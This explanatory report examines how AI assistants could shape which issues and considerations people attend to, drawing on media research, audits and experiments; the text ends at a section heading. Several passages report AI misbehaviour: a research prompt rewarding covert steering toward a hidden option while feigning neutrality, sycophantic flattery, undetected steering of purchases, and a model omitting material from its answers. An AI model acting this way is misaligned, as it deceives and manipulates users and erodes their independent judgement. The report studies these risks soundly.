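# Epistemic Capture by AI Systems: How Assistants Could Shape What People Think About

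## What is epistemic capture?

Epistemic capture by AI is the possibility that people who rely on AI assistants gradually adopt the questions, considerations and framings that the assistants supply, and stop noticing alternatives. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.) In this report, an assistant is a conversational product that runs on a large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The idea extends older research on newspapers and television, and it concerns what people pay attention to as well as what they conclude.

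Suppose a town council wants to replace the parking bays on the main street with a bus lane. A resident who has not followed the dispute asks an assistant what the arguments are. The assistant says that buses would run faster, shopkeepers fear for their trade, and the air might improve. Each statement is accurate and the tone is fair. The resident thinks it over, decides narrowly in favour, and goes to the public meeting with a good question about trade. But the bays include the only disabled parking near the clinic. The resident never considers this because the assistant does not mention it, not because anyone argued that it was unimportant.

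One such conversation does little harm, and a leaflet or a neighbour could have left the same gap. It would be part of a larger problem if the gap lasted and nobody could see it. As a working definition, epistemic capture is a lasting state in which an AI system largely sets the questions, considerations and framings people use, and those people are poorly placed to notice or correct its influence.

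The definition has four parts. The influence has to reach questions and framings as well as verdicts. If half the town opposed the bus lane but everyone weighed the same three considerations, their disagreement wouldn't show that they had thought independently. The influence also has to persist, either because people keep a framing after the conversation or because each new conversation renews it. People must also depend on one source, or on several that make the same errors. A second assistant is little help if it omits what the first one omitted, which is fairly likely if both learned from much the same text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of epistemic "monocultures" that favour certain ways of gathering information, framing problems and evaluating evidence.

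The remaining part is weak correction. *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper on how machine-made wording becomes normal usage, distinguishes trust from confidence. People trust a source after giving some thought to whether it is reliable. With confidence, they accept wording because it appears in the familiar flow of their work, and nothing prompts them to doubt it.

Epistemic capture doesn't require intent. A company or a government might steer an assistant on purpose, but capture could also grow out of habits of the model that nobody chose or examined. The term has no settled definition. Policy writers have also used it for interest groups that shape the categories officials think in, as when a bank supervisor comes to see risk the way the banks' own models define it. In both uses, the captured party still reasons, perhaps well, but with somebody else's categories. The definition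 also sets no threshold for "largely".

### Agenda-setting, framing and priming

Communication researchers were studying this sort of influence decades before chatbots, and they have three concepts for it.

Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think are important, as distinct from what they think about those issues. The founding study is Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much attention each issue got in the newspapers, news magazines and television newscasts that reached the town. The correlation between the voters' concerns and the issues that got major coverage was about 0.97, where 1 would be complete agreement. This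 is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because it compares averages over a handful of broad issues and cannot show whether the voters followed the press or the press followed the voters. poltextLAB's *Agenda-setting studies in public policy in the age of AI* (2026) describes a review of more than fifty years of research that builds on the idea.

Framing is how a source presents an issue once it has come up. Robert Entman defined it in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text (that is, making them seem more prominent or important to a person at a given time), so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. In a well-known 1997 study, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports on the same planned Ku Klux Klan rally. One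 report treated the rally as a question of free speech, and the other treated it as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan speak.

Priming changes the standards people use to judge. An issue that is fresh in their minds weighs more in their next overall judgement, even if nobody has linked the two. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) edited extra stories into a week of evening newscasts and showed them to participants. Viewers whose extra stories were about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more serious problem, and gave President Carter's record on defence more weight when they rated his overall performance. Because the researchers decided who saw which newscast, this result shows the direction of cause, unlike the Chapel Hill correlation.

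These concepts fit assistants imperfectly. Newspaper readers see a front page they didn't ask for, whereas the resident chose to ask about the bus lane. The user normally sets the topic, which limits how far an assistant can set the agenda in the Chapel Hill sense. The assistant works at the next level down, deciding what counts as relevant to that topic. Its choices are also harder to compare with others. Someone looking at two newspapers on a stand can see at a glance that editors disagree about what matters, but a chat user usually sees only one answer.

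### Persuasion, misinformation and the filter bubble

Three related concerns are easy to confuse with capture. The first is persuasion, which moves a person towards a position but also gives them an argument they can dispute. The assistant in the example didn't argue for any position. It could have supplied every consideration the resident used and still left the verdict open, so a survey with only the question "for or against?" would not have detected its influence.

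Misinformation consists of false claims, and its natural remedy is fact-checking. But a fact-checker would have passed all three statements about the bus lane. As *Technohybridism* argues, one has to ask not only whether a claim is true or justified, but also how the concepts people use to state it became established and "which alternatives became less salient".

In 2011, the writer and activist Eli Pariser used the term "filter bubble" for the situation of web users whose feeds and search results match the tastes they have already shown. Filter bubbles separate people by showing each of them a different selection. Epistemic capture does not require personalisation, and in its simplest form everyone gets the same three considerations. Showing everyone the same material therefore breaks filter bubbles but might deepen capture.

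In practice, epistemic capture can overlap with persuasion and filter bubbles. An assistant can persuade people by leaving things out, and one that tailors its answers could create a filter bubble and epistemic capture at the same time. The distinctions matter mostly when interpreting evidence, because a study of false beliefs or changed votes may be only weak evidence of what people have stopped considering.

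### How the worry took shape

Wihbey (2024), a media scholar at Northeastern University, gave an early extended account of epistemic capture by AI in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*. He argued that machines will increasingly mediate what people believe to be true and worth attention, and that "epistemic capture or lock-in" is a pronounced risk. (Lock-in means that a set of ideas has become dominant and new evidence no longer dislodges it.) Models learn from records of the past, but much of what matters in a democracy is not yet on record. People know more than they can say, they hide unpopular preferences until others reveal theirs, and they form views by talking to one another. Wihbey calls this mismatch "epistemic anachronism". It does more damage than it would if models only described opinion, because people act on models' output, and their actions and words become training data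 for the next model.

The paper illustrates this with an imagined local newspaper. Entrepreneurs launch an outlet in a region that has lost its press. An AI agent trained on every past story about the area collects records of meetings, police activity and sports, emails residents for comment, and writes the news with hardly any staff. The coverage is reliable and a bit dull, but the agent also selects what is important and how to tell it. Residents read the coverage and adjust what they do, and the agent then reports what they did. *AI and Epistemic Risk* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with Wihbey and the information scientist Elise Silva, gives the example of a school board meeting. A story brings approving or angry parents to the meeting, and their attendance becomes the next story. After enough rounds, it is hard to tell what the town would have cared about without the agent's coverage.

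Epistemic capture also poses a problem for people who build AI. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, presupposes values that exist before the system does. If the system shapes those values, then, as Wihbey observes, alignment becomes "AI aligning with itself".

This is a conceptual argument with a hypothetical case and no measurements. It relies on a notion of "organic" cognition, meaning thought that machines have not substantially shaped, but it is unclear who still has much of that after a century of broadcasting and two decades of search engines. The charge of anachronism is also weaker now that assistants commonly look up current sources. An agent that reads this morning's council minutes is not confined to the past, though its sense of which minutes matter may be. Another objection is that human journalists have always used predictable framings. Wihbey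 accepts this but sets it aside as "in some ways beside the point", because the question is whether machines align with human values. That seems too quick, since it matters a great deal to the residents whether the AI outlet is narrower than what they had before. They had no outlet before, and Wihbey allows that the new one might be a net gain. A better answer to the objection is that a region relying on one model gets a single set of biases instead of the several it would get from several newspapers.

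In their position paper *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis from the newsroom to the whole circulation of ideas. They describe AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. An assistant that drafts a letter to the council is a producer, one that summarises other people's letters is a mediator, and a model that later learns from the letters is a receiver. They trace "hidden influence" to the way developers build these systems and argue that social dynamics can amplify it into something dangerous. They also think early intervention could reverse the outcome, which is slightly at odds with the more fatalistic readings of lock-in.

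The broadest statement so far is *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose 30 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologists David Rand and Gordon Pennycook. It describes three mechanisms by which AI could damage people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which includes deliberate misuse as well as unintended harms such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people leave thinking they used to do to AI and may lose the ability to do it. The third is feedback loops, between people and AI systems or among AI systems, that narrow the range of ideas both draw on. According to the paper, these loops already make ideas more alike and may later fragment them,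 and the three mechanisms probably amplify one another.

Capture is narrower than the "epistemic risks" of that title, and it depends on some of the mechanisms more than others. Offloading would create the dependence and much of the failure to correct, and feedback loops would make capture persist and spread. Ordinary persuasion is the least essential mechanism, though it is the easiest to test. Yang and colleagues also see in the evidence a potential "unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though one that will not work by default. These papers are not independent, since Wihbey co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Zhonghao He and Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote both that paper and the 2026 one.

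### How an assistant works, and how to read an experiment

An assistant's habits come from several stages. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and from this it learns which points usually accompany which topics. They then refine it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid raters judge sample answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind of answers they score highly. The raters' idea of a clear and balanced reply (three tidy considerations, perhaps) can become the model's standard reply. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that this method may also reward models for manipulating users, but that there is little evidence on how large such effects will be. The company that offers the product, or another firm that builds on it, then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions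 that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. Many assistants also perform retrieval, which means they look up outside sources and use some of them to build the answer. The disabled parking bays could have dropped out at any of these stages, and the resident can't tell which.

To find out whether such an omission changes anyone's thinking, researchers run randomised experiments. They randomly assign people to use an assistant or do something else, then compare the groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use assistants differ from those who do not, for example in age and education, and a plain comparison would mix those differences up with the assistant's effect. The result also depends on what the other group did. An assistant's effect may look large compared with reading nothing but ordinary compared with reading a newspaper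 article. The choice of outcome matters as much, and an experiment that records only people's verdicts would miss the resident's case.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (SD), the standard deviation being a measure of how widely answers normally spread around their average:

effect in SD = (average of the assistant group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

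Suppose people rate the bus lane from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the assistant group averages 55 and the comparison group 50, the effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the median of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile, which social scientists conventionally call a small shift. With 500 people in each group, the usual 95% margin of error due to chance is about 0.12 SD either way, so the experiment could not reliably detect a true effect of 0.05 SD. Reducing the margin to 0.05 SD takes about 3,100 people per group. This is a problem for studying capture, which might well consist of many effects too small for a typical experiment to detect.

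### How many people use assistants for news and politics

Assistants can hardly capture people who do not use them. The Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 51% of U.S. adults still did not use chatbots in February 2026, while 24% used them daily.

A minority of people get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August 2026 in which 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year before. Another 20% do so rarely and 65% never, and only 1% prefer chatbots to other sources of news. In the same survey, 63% said they get news from television at least sometimes, and 88% from digital devices of all kinds (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). Globally, weekly use of chatbots for news has risen from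 7% to 10%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, summarized in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among active users, 44% trust the news they get this way. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources, where they might discover what an answer left out.

The numbers are even smaller for elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of 5,273 US adults were doing so in mid-October, a few weeks before the midterms. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of voters in Scotland in the week before that year's parliamentary election. It found that 71% had never used a chatbot for election purposes, but 7% had used one to help decide their vote, rising to 13% among 16- to 24-year-olds. That age group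 was also the most likely to think AI biased, at 48% compared with 40% of all respondents. Higher use and wariness can therefore go together, which is some evidence against the idea that users have stopped noticing AI's influence. But wariness of bias may help readers question a slanted sentence without helping them work out what has been left out.

Dependence on a single source is therefore rare for news at present, and these figures count against the claim that capture has already happened to the public at large. But they may understate people's exposure. People can see what an AI system has selected without using a chatbot. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of US adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Framing also matters for many questions that a survey would not count as news or politics. The resident with the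 bus lane, for example, might truthfully have told a pollster that chatbots played no part in their news. About four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, according to the Pew Research Center, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work.

### Five claims

The worry is justified only if five separate claims are all true, and each needs its own evidence. For example, a strong effect that faded by the next morning would support the first two claims but count against the third.

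1. Assistants select and frame in systematic ways. If their omissions were random, one resident would miss the parking bays and another the air quality, and the town as a whole would lose little.
2. Users take this selection over. They come away with the assistant's considerations and framings as their own working set, where they might have skimmed the answer, discounted it or added to it from what they already knew.
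3. The effect lasts or builds up, so that months of ordinary use leave a mark that a single conversation does not.
4. It narrows whole populations. Each person could settle into a narrower view while the public as a whole stayed as varied as before, provided that different people narrowed in different directions.
5. People fail to notice or correct it, even though they have friends, rival sources and their own experience to check against. In the bus lane case, all it would take is one person at the public meeting who uses the clinic.

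## How does an assistant select and frame what a user sees?

Suppose a resident asks an assistant, "Should my town build a reservoir?" People who have followed the dispute for years would raise eight considerations: supply in dry summers, water bills, the farms the reservoir would flood, wildlife, leaks in the existing mains, whether the demand forecast is sound, construction traffic, and who would own the reservoir. The assistant lists five: dry summers, bills, farms, wildlife, and hydroelectric power, which nobody plans to generate there. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two scores for such an answer. Coverage is the share of people's viewpoints that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that people hold.

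coverage = shared viewpoints ÷ viewpoints people hold = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

validity = shared viewpoints ÷ viewpoints in the answer = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

Both scores depend on who drew up the list of eight. A list from the water company might not mention leaks either. Yet leaks could decide the matter, because a town whose mains lose a quarter of their water may not need a reservoir. Leaks can be left out of the answer at several points.

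### Training and hidden instructions

A model's training text contains many arguments about dams and reservoirs, and the model most readily produces the points that recur in them. Some of those arguments mention leaks, but this town's leaks may appear only in an appendix to the water company's annual report. Without further information, the model gives the resident something like an average of other towns' disputes.

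Models differ in their defaults. *MillStone* (2025), a test of the positions that models take on controversial issues, found twelve issues on which the share of answers on one side differed by more than 80 percentage points between models. On sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, the share was 100% for Llama 3.1 405B and 2.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is some evidence that assistants did not all share a single slant in 2025. But two models can take opposite positions on an issue and still leave out the same considerations.

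What a model learns also depends on what data its developer can get. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how routine product decisions at AI companies gradually shape what people can learn from AI answers. One of its cases is the auction of internal data from the defunct Spirit Airlines, including about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. On 14 August 2026, Spirit named Google the winning bidder at $10 million. The sale was not yet final when the paper was written, and Google had promised to remove personal information first. Working companies don't sell their email archives, so a model might learn how businesses operate disproportionately from businesses that failed. Klonick and DiResta note that nobody outside Google knows how it would use or weigh the data, and they don't predict that a model would assume every company is like Spirit. They worry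 that a bankruptcy court, whose job is to get money for creditors, has no reason to ask whether the resulting training data is representative.

The system prompt also affects what a user sees. A council, a water company and a campaign group could put the same model on their websites and, by writing different prompts, get different answers about the reservoir. An honest prompt and a manipulative one can look similar, as two prompts written for experiments show. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the neutral version instructs the assistant to "provide balanced pros/cons and let the user decide". A prompt in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) also requires a balanced discussion of all the options and a display of neutrality throughout. But it offers the assistant 100 points if the user comes to prefer a hidden favourite and none if the user prefers the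 best option, and it adds that the user should feel "they reached this conclusion on their own".

Even the neutral prompt limits what the conversation can cover. It requires the user's original topic to remain "the dominant frame at all times" and allows at most one sentence on an unrelated issue before the assistant returns to the topic. If a resident asked about the reservoir and then brought up the leaks, how far they could discuss the leaks would depend on whether the model judged them to be related. The assistant could assess the reservoir fairly and still keep the conversation on the wrong question.

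An assistant can steer users' choices without their noticing. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants talked to a shopping assistant that subtly pushed one of two products, then made a hypothetical purchase. The researchers estimate that 36% of consumers would switch their choice if the assistant pushed the other product. However, a wrong choice had no consequences for participants, and people with a real stake in a decision would be harder to steer.

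### Whether it searches, and which sources it uses

A web search could bring the leaks into the answer, if the assistant runs one. For *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, had 2,009 chatbot users look up political topics with a chatbot built into a survey and running on GPT-4.1 mini. Only 43.3% of their prompts triggered a web search. The strongest predictor of a search was whether the prompt asked about current events. When people chose their own topic, prompts with an explicit time word such as "today" led to a search 95.4% of the time, against 60.1% for the others. Opinion questions, such as "Should my town build a reservoir?", mostly led to no search, and the model answered from its training alone. Adding the word "latest" might have led the model to base its answer on search results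 instead, which few residents would guess. Other assistants may search more readily.

When an assistant does search, its choice of sources can change within days. Klonick and DiResta cite figures from Promptwatch, an analytics company, on how often ChatGPT's search answers cited Reddit, a large discussion site. Reddit's share of citations held at 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August 2026. It began to fall on 8 August, the day ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries, and averaged 0.52% from 14 to 17 August, a drop of 86%. OpenAI gave no explanation. An earlier drop in September 2025, from roughly 10% to 2%, coincided with Google's decision to stop letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. Another analytics company, Semrush, doubted that this explained the whole drop. A complaint about low water pressure on the hill is more likely to appear on a discussion site than in an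 official report, so a change like this could affect the answer to the reservoir question. However, citation share doesn't measure how much a source shaped the text of an answer.

AI systems can also keep citing a source after it has stopped being updated. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI, appears not to have updated an article since 24 April 2026. An analysis of more than 34,000 of its pages found no decisions on suggested corrections for over three months and more than 13,000 suggestions stuck in review. By one estimate, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, with ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode citing it most often. A visitor to Grokipedia might notice that its news was old, but someone reading a chatbot's answer may not know that the answer draws on Grokipedia.

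These cases show that sources shift. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) tested whether the resulting selection is narrow. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked three models with web search for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, and searched Google News for the same topics.

| System | Results returned | Different websites overall | Average outlets per topic |
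|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

GPT-4o mini and Claude cited fewer outlets per topic than Google News, a statistically significant difference that remained after Minici and colleagues controlled for the number of results. Gemini's difference was not significant. GPT-4o mini also relied more heavily on a few outlets. Telling the models that the reader was rich or poor, old or young, or on the left or right made no significant difference, so the narrowing was common to all readers rather than a filter bubble.

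Each model favoured some sources over others. All three gave less prominence to the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* than Google News did. GPT-4o mini and Claude leaned somewhat further right in their choice of outlets, and Gemini leaned slightly left. Claude favoured official and campaigning bodies, including the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Human Rights Watch. In the reservoir example, a preference like Claude's would include the ministry and a wildlife charity, but might leave out the retired engineer who has been writing to the local paper about the mains.

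Narrower selection did not mean worse sources. On the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news outlets, GPT-4o mini's sources were markedly more factual than those of Google News, and Claude's slightly less so. On Wikipedia's list of reliable sources, all three models did better than Google News. The number of outlets is also a poor measure of the range of considerations a user sees, since eleven outlets might cover a dispute from every side and twenty might reprint one agency story. The audit covered lists of links, whereas users usually get a written answer, and developers have since replaced these models.

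### Five bullets or eight

Even an assistant with good sources must decide how much to say, and short answers leave things out. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tried to measure omission by comparing what different models wrote about political figures. For example, it counted an omission when 80% of the models accused someone of a crime and another model didn't mention it. By that measure, GPT-4o left out a crime for 9% of 310 figures. The models with high omission rates, such as Claude, YandexGPT and the Chinese assistant Wenxiaoyan, also gave shorter answers on average, so some of what looks like tact or censorship may be brevity. The method can't detect anything that nearly all the models leave out, which is a serious limitation for studying epistemic capture.

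Order and wording also matter. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), which examines how AI summaries might bias their readers, draws on older psychological research in which people gave priority to the information they met first (primacy) or most recently (recency). An answer that opens with empty taps in August and mentions the farms only in its fourth bullet differs from one that starts with the farms, even though both would score the same on a checklist of points covered. Similarly, "a quarter of the water leaks away" gives a different impression from "the mains deliver 75% of supply".

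*MillStone* found 19 issues on which more than 30% of Claude Opus 4's answers supported neither side. When the researchers supplied balanced arguments with the question, the refusals disappeared, so the model's reticence depended on the material it was given rather than on a fixed policy about the topic. The resident can at least see a refusal and may look elsewhere, but a hedge can do more to frame the question. "It depends on how your community weighs growth against nature" sounds modest, but it presents the reservoir as a clash of values when the deciding issue might be a number in the water company's accounts.

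### Questions that narrow the choice

The assistant may ask a question before it answers, such as whether a resident would rather build something new or save water. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) treat this as a mathematical problem in *Controlling the Conversation*. They are at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, and did much of the work while all three were at Google Research.

In one model, a platform has n options to offer and knows how much it gains from each. It does not know what the options are worth to the user, and at first neither does the user. The platform asks questions that each divide the options into groups. The user sees each group's average value to them, picks the group with the highest average, and answers further questions until one option remains.

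Suppose the town has four ways to secure its water and the resident, if they knew everything, would value leak repairs at 9, the reservoir at 6, water meters at 4 and a pipeline from the next valley at 1. Two reasonable questions then lead to different conclusions.

| The assistant's question | What the resident compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The reservoir, or something else?" | 6 against an average of 4.7 | The reservoir |
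| "Build something new, or save water?" | 3.5 against 6.5, then leak repairs (9) against meters (4) | Leak repairs |

Neither question contains a falsehood, and the resident always picks the group that looks better. The first question groups the excellent option with a terrible one, so the reservoir wins.

The platform's power is limited because the user always moves to a group with at least the current average, so the final choice can never be worth less to them than the average of all the options, here 5. No sequence of questions could lead this resident to meters or the pipeline. The platform also doesn't know users' values in advance. If it always asks in the same order, it will do badly with some users, and in the worst case it gets almost none of what it could have got had it known their values. By choosing at random which option to propose first, with carefully calculated odds, it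 can guarantee itself at least 1/(n − 1) of that amount on average when there are n options, or a third when there are four. Writing for Bocconi, Banchio compares the fixed strategy to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish. He also concludes that a predictable assistant is fragile, which is awkward for people who want algorithms to be fully transparent. But this fragility is a problem for the platform, and a user whose interests differ from the platform's might welcome it.

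In the result closest to epistemic capture, users know nothing about what the platform has hidden and have nowhere else to go, so its best policy is to show them only the option it profits from most. But if users can tell roughly what the hidden options are worth and will leave when those look better, hiding them never increases the platform's profit. Whether omission works therefore depends on what users already know, and a resident who had heard about the leaks would be hard to steer this way.

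Banchio and colleagues' work is theoretical and had no participants. Their imaginary user never wonders why a question was framed a certain way, and can't reject the options and ask about something else. Real people can, but they may do so less when the assistant leads. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), the same people discussed health questions with two AIs, one that asked clarifying questions and an ordinary one. They were much more likely to supply details when the first AI asked for them. With the ordinary AI, they more often volunteered new questions, and were relatively more likely to change the subject or end the conversation earlier. More of the agenda therefore comes from the AI when it asks clarifying questions, though that isn't necessarily a loss, since a patient who answers a doctor's questions may well get better advice.

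### Suggestions for what to ask

Many products suggest questions before the user has typed anything. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and the assistant Doubao, for people who open the app with "a vague need but no explicit query intent". The system infers a user's interests from summaries of earlier sessions, writes personalised opening lines, and learns which ones keep people engaged. In live tests on one of the world's largest assistants, clicks on the suggestions rose by 94.25% and the number of days people used the product rose by 1.84%. ByteDance has since put the system into production. The gap between the two figures suggests that it is much easier to change what people click on than how often they come back. These figures don't show whether the suggestions replaced questions people would otherwise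 have asked or started conversations that would not have happened.

An assistant may suggest follow-up questions after an answer. *Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on an online shopping assistant, includes the instructions for generating them. The model must write three short options from the user's perspective, so a user who clicks one asks the assistant's question as their own. If the user's intention is clear but broad, the options should narrow it to details or next steps. If it is already specific, they should broaden it with "complementary, alternative, or exploratory questions". "Should my town build a reservoir?" is fairly broad, so this rule would probably lead to options about cost, timetable and design, all of which assume the reservoir will be built. A more specific question about the height of the dam might be more likely to lead to an option about the leaks, because the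 model would then have to broaden the topic.

Suggestions may matter most once people run out of questions. In the German study, 56.2% of first follow-up messages on a self-chosen topic went deeper into it, but only 13.7% of third follow-ups did. By then, people often wrote "yes" or "thanks". Medienanstalt NRW also thinks the interface influences the opening message. About 69% of first prompts were questions, and the input box included an invitation to ask one.

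### The user's own frame

Much of the framing also comes from users, who put assumptions into their prompts that the assistant repeats in its answers. A resident who asks "Why does my town need a reservoir?" has already assumed that the town needs one.

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) measured how much such wording matters when the facts stay the same. They turned 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and simulated household robotics into 54,756 questions, which differed in whether they named the right answer or a wrong one, in phrasing, and in where the assumption appeared. In one case, a customer wanted to sue a chain store over a branch that had since closed. A legal expert had labeled the problem as one about the courts, not consumer law. In an illustrative example, a model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?"

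The researchers tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time. Accuracy rose to 70–90% when the question named the right answer, and was 48–62% when it named a wrong one. Adding a misleading premise to an otherwise neutral question did far less harm than naming a wrong answer. Within each model family, larger models were generally less affected by misleading wording.

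In the most dramatic result, no model answered every yes-or-no version of even one case correctly. That is a very strict test, because each case had at least 54 versions. A model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 6% of cases. The models were also smaller than those behind the leading assistants, had to answer in a few words without reasoning first, and saw no political questions. For an everyday question about a reservoir, the results are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

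Kim and colleagues distinguish framing effects, in which the model reasons from an assumption in the question, from sycophancy, in which it responds to the person asking. A sycophantic model might judge the reservoir scheme more favourably after a resident says they have campaigned for it for years, or gets annoyed at an objection. Sycophancy probably comes from training. People tend to rate answers more highly when the answers agree with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. It later listed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that the phrasing of users' messages affects how sycophantic models are.

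Stating an opinion in a prompt may have little effect on a model's answer. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts, ten times each, on ten topics ranging from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Every prompt began with a belief and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. Some also included an instruction to focus on reasons that supported the belief, or on reasons that challenged it. The prompts were balanced so that a model that ignored these cues would still go along with them half the time. With explicit instructions, models complied in 63–84% of answers, depending on the topic. Gemini 3 Pro complied most often (84%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 least often (59%). When the prompt only stated a belief, agreement ranged from 43% to 57%, and was significantly above half on four topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights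 and the Second World War. The tests may overstate the significance of these results because they count repeated runs of the same prompt as independent evidence.

High compliance is not obviously a fault, because someone who asks for supporting reasons has asked for one side. Compliance is worse when the model changes its answer to a factual question about a triangle. The models' brief explanations are more relevant to epistemic capture than their yes-or-no answers. Adas and colleagues observed that on matters of opinion, the models picked existing arguments that fitted the answer and often ignored opposing ones. A user who asked only for support would see a tidy case without the opposing arguments.

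In the German study, most first prompts were single questions in neutral language, and explicit agreement and explicit disagreement with the chatbot each appeared in fewer than 7% of follow-ups. This suggests that political searches give chatbots fewer cues for sycophancy than some experiments assume, although people with strong views on a subject may behave differently. But the study judged neutrality by looking for emotionally loaded words, so "Why does my town need a reservoir?" would count as neutral even though it assumes the town needs one.

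An assistant that repeats a user's own framing does not capture the user by supplying a frame, but it can still keep relevant facts out of view, such as a water company's leaks. People also often borrow their wording from others. If a town's residents all repeated the company's phrase "securing our future supply," the assistant would confirm that framing to each of them separately.

### Deliberate, commercial and accidental selection

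In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in reply to posts about baseball salaries and other unrelated topics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then published Grok's system prompts. This deliberate interference with what users saw failed within hours because the replies were so obviously irrelevant that anyone could notice and screenshot them.

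An instruction to leave something out would not have produced such a screenshot. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, found few outright refusals on sensitive topics. But when the researchers compared the model's written reasoning with its final answers, they found that some material in the reasoning was missing from the answers or stated more vaguely. This happened most with prompts that mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilise people. The researchers attribute this to censorship, which is plausible given the pattern, though the comparison alone cannot show who decided what. The comparison was possible only because DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and someone who saw just the answer could not have spotted an omission without already knowing what was missing.

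Commercial influence is harder to establish. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships and found that GPT-4o mini ranked them higher, and gave them a larger share of its results, than the other systems did. This could reflect favouritism, or a licence may make an outlet's articles easier to retrieve. However, ChatGPT's citations of Reddit collapsed even though Reddit has a licensing deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance's opening suggestions are a clearer commercial case because the company built them to increase engagement, although it had no apparent interest in which topics people chose.

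Some selection is unintended. Google may have limited its search results without considering the effect on ChatGPT's sources, and a rater who prefers short answers doesn't intend for the assistant to leave out leak repairs. Klonick and DiResta argue that such decisions can each be sensible and still together produce a public source of knowledge that outsiders can't inspect or contest. They concede that newspapers and encyclopedias were never neutral, but readers could at least see which institution had made the choice.

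## Do assistants change which issues and considerations seem important?

Very little research answers this question directly. Researchers know much more about what assistants emphasise than about whether users come to emphasise the same things. The closest studies are a 2021 Dutch survey of voice-assistant users and a 2026 experiment on the values people bring to a dilemma. Neither tests whether a modern assistant changes which public issues people think are important. Communication researchers took up the subject only recently. ISPR's *Revisiting Agenda-Setting Theory in the Age of AI* (2025) is a call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Communication and Change*.

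### What chatbots emphasise before an election

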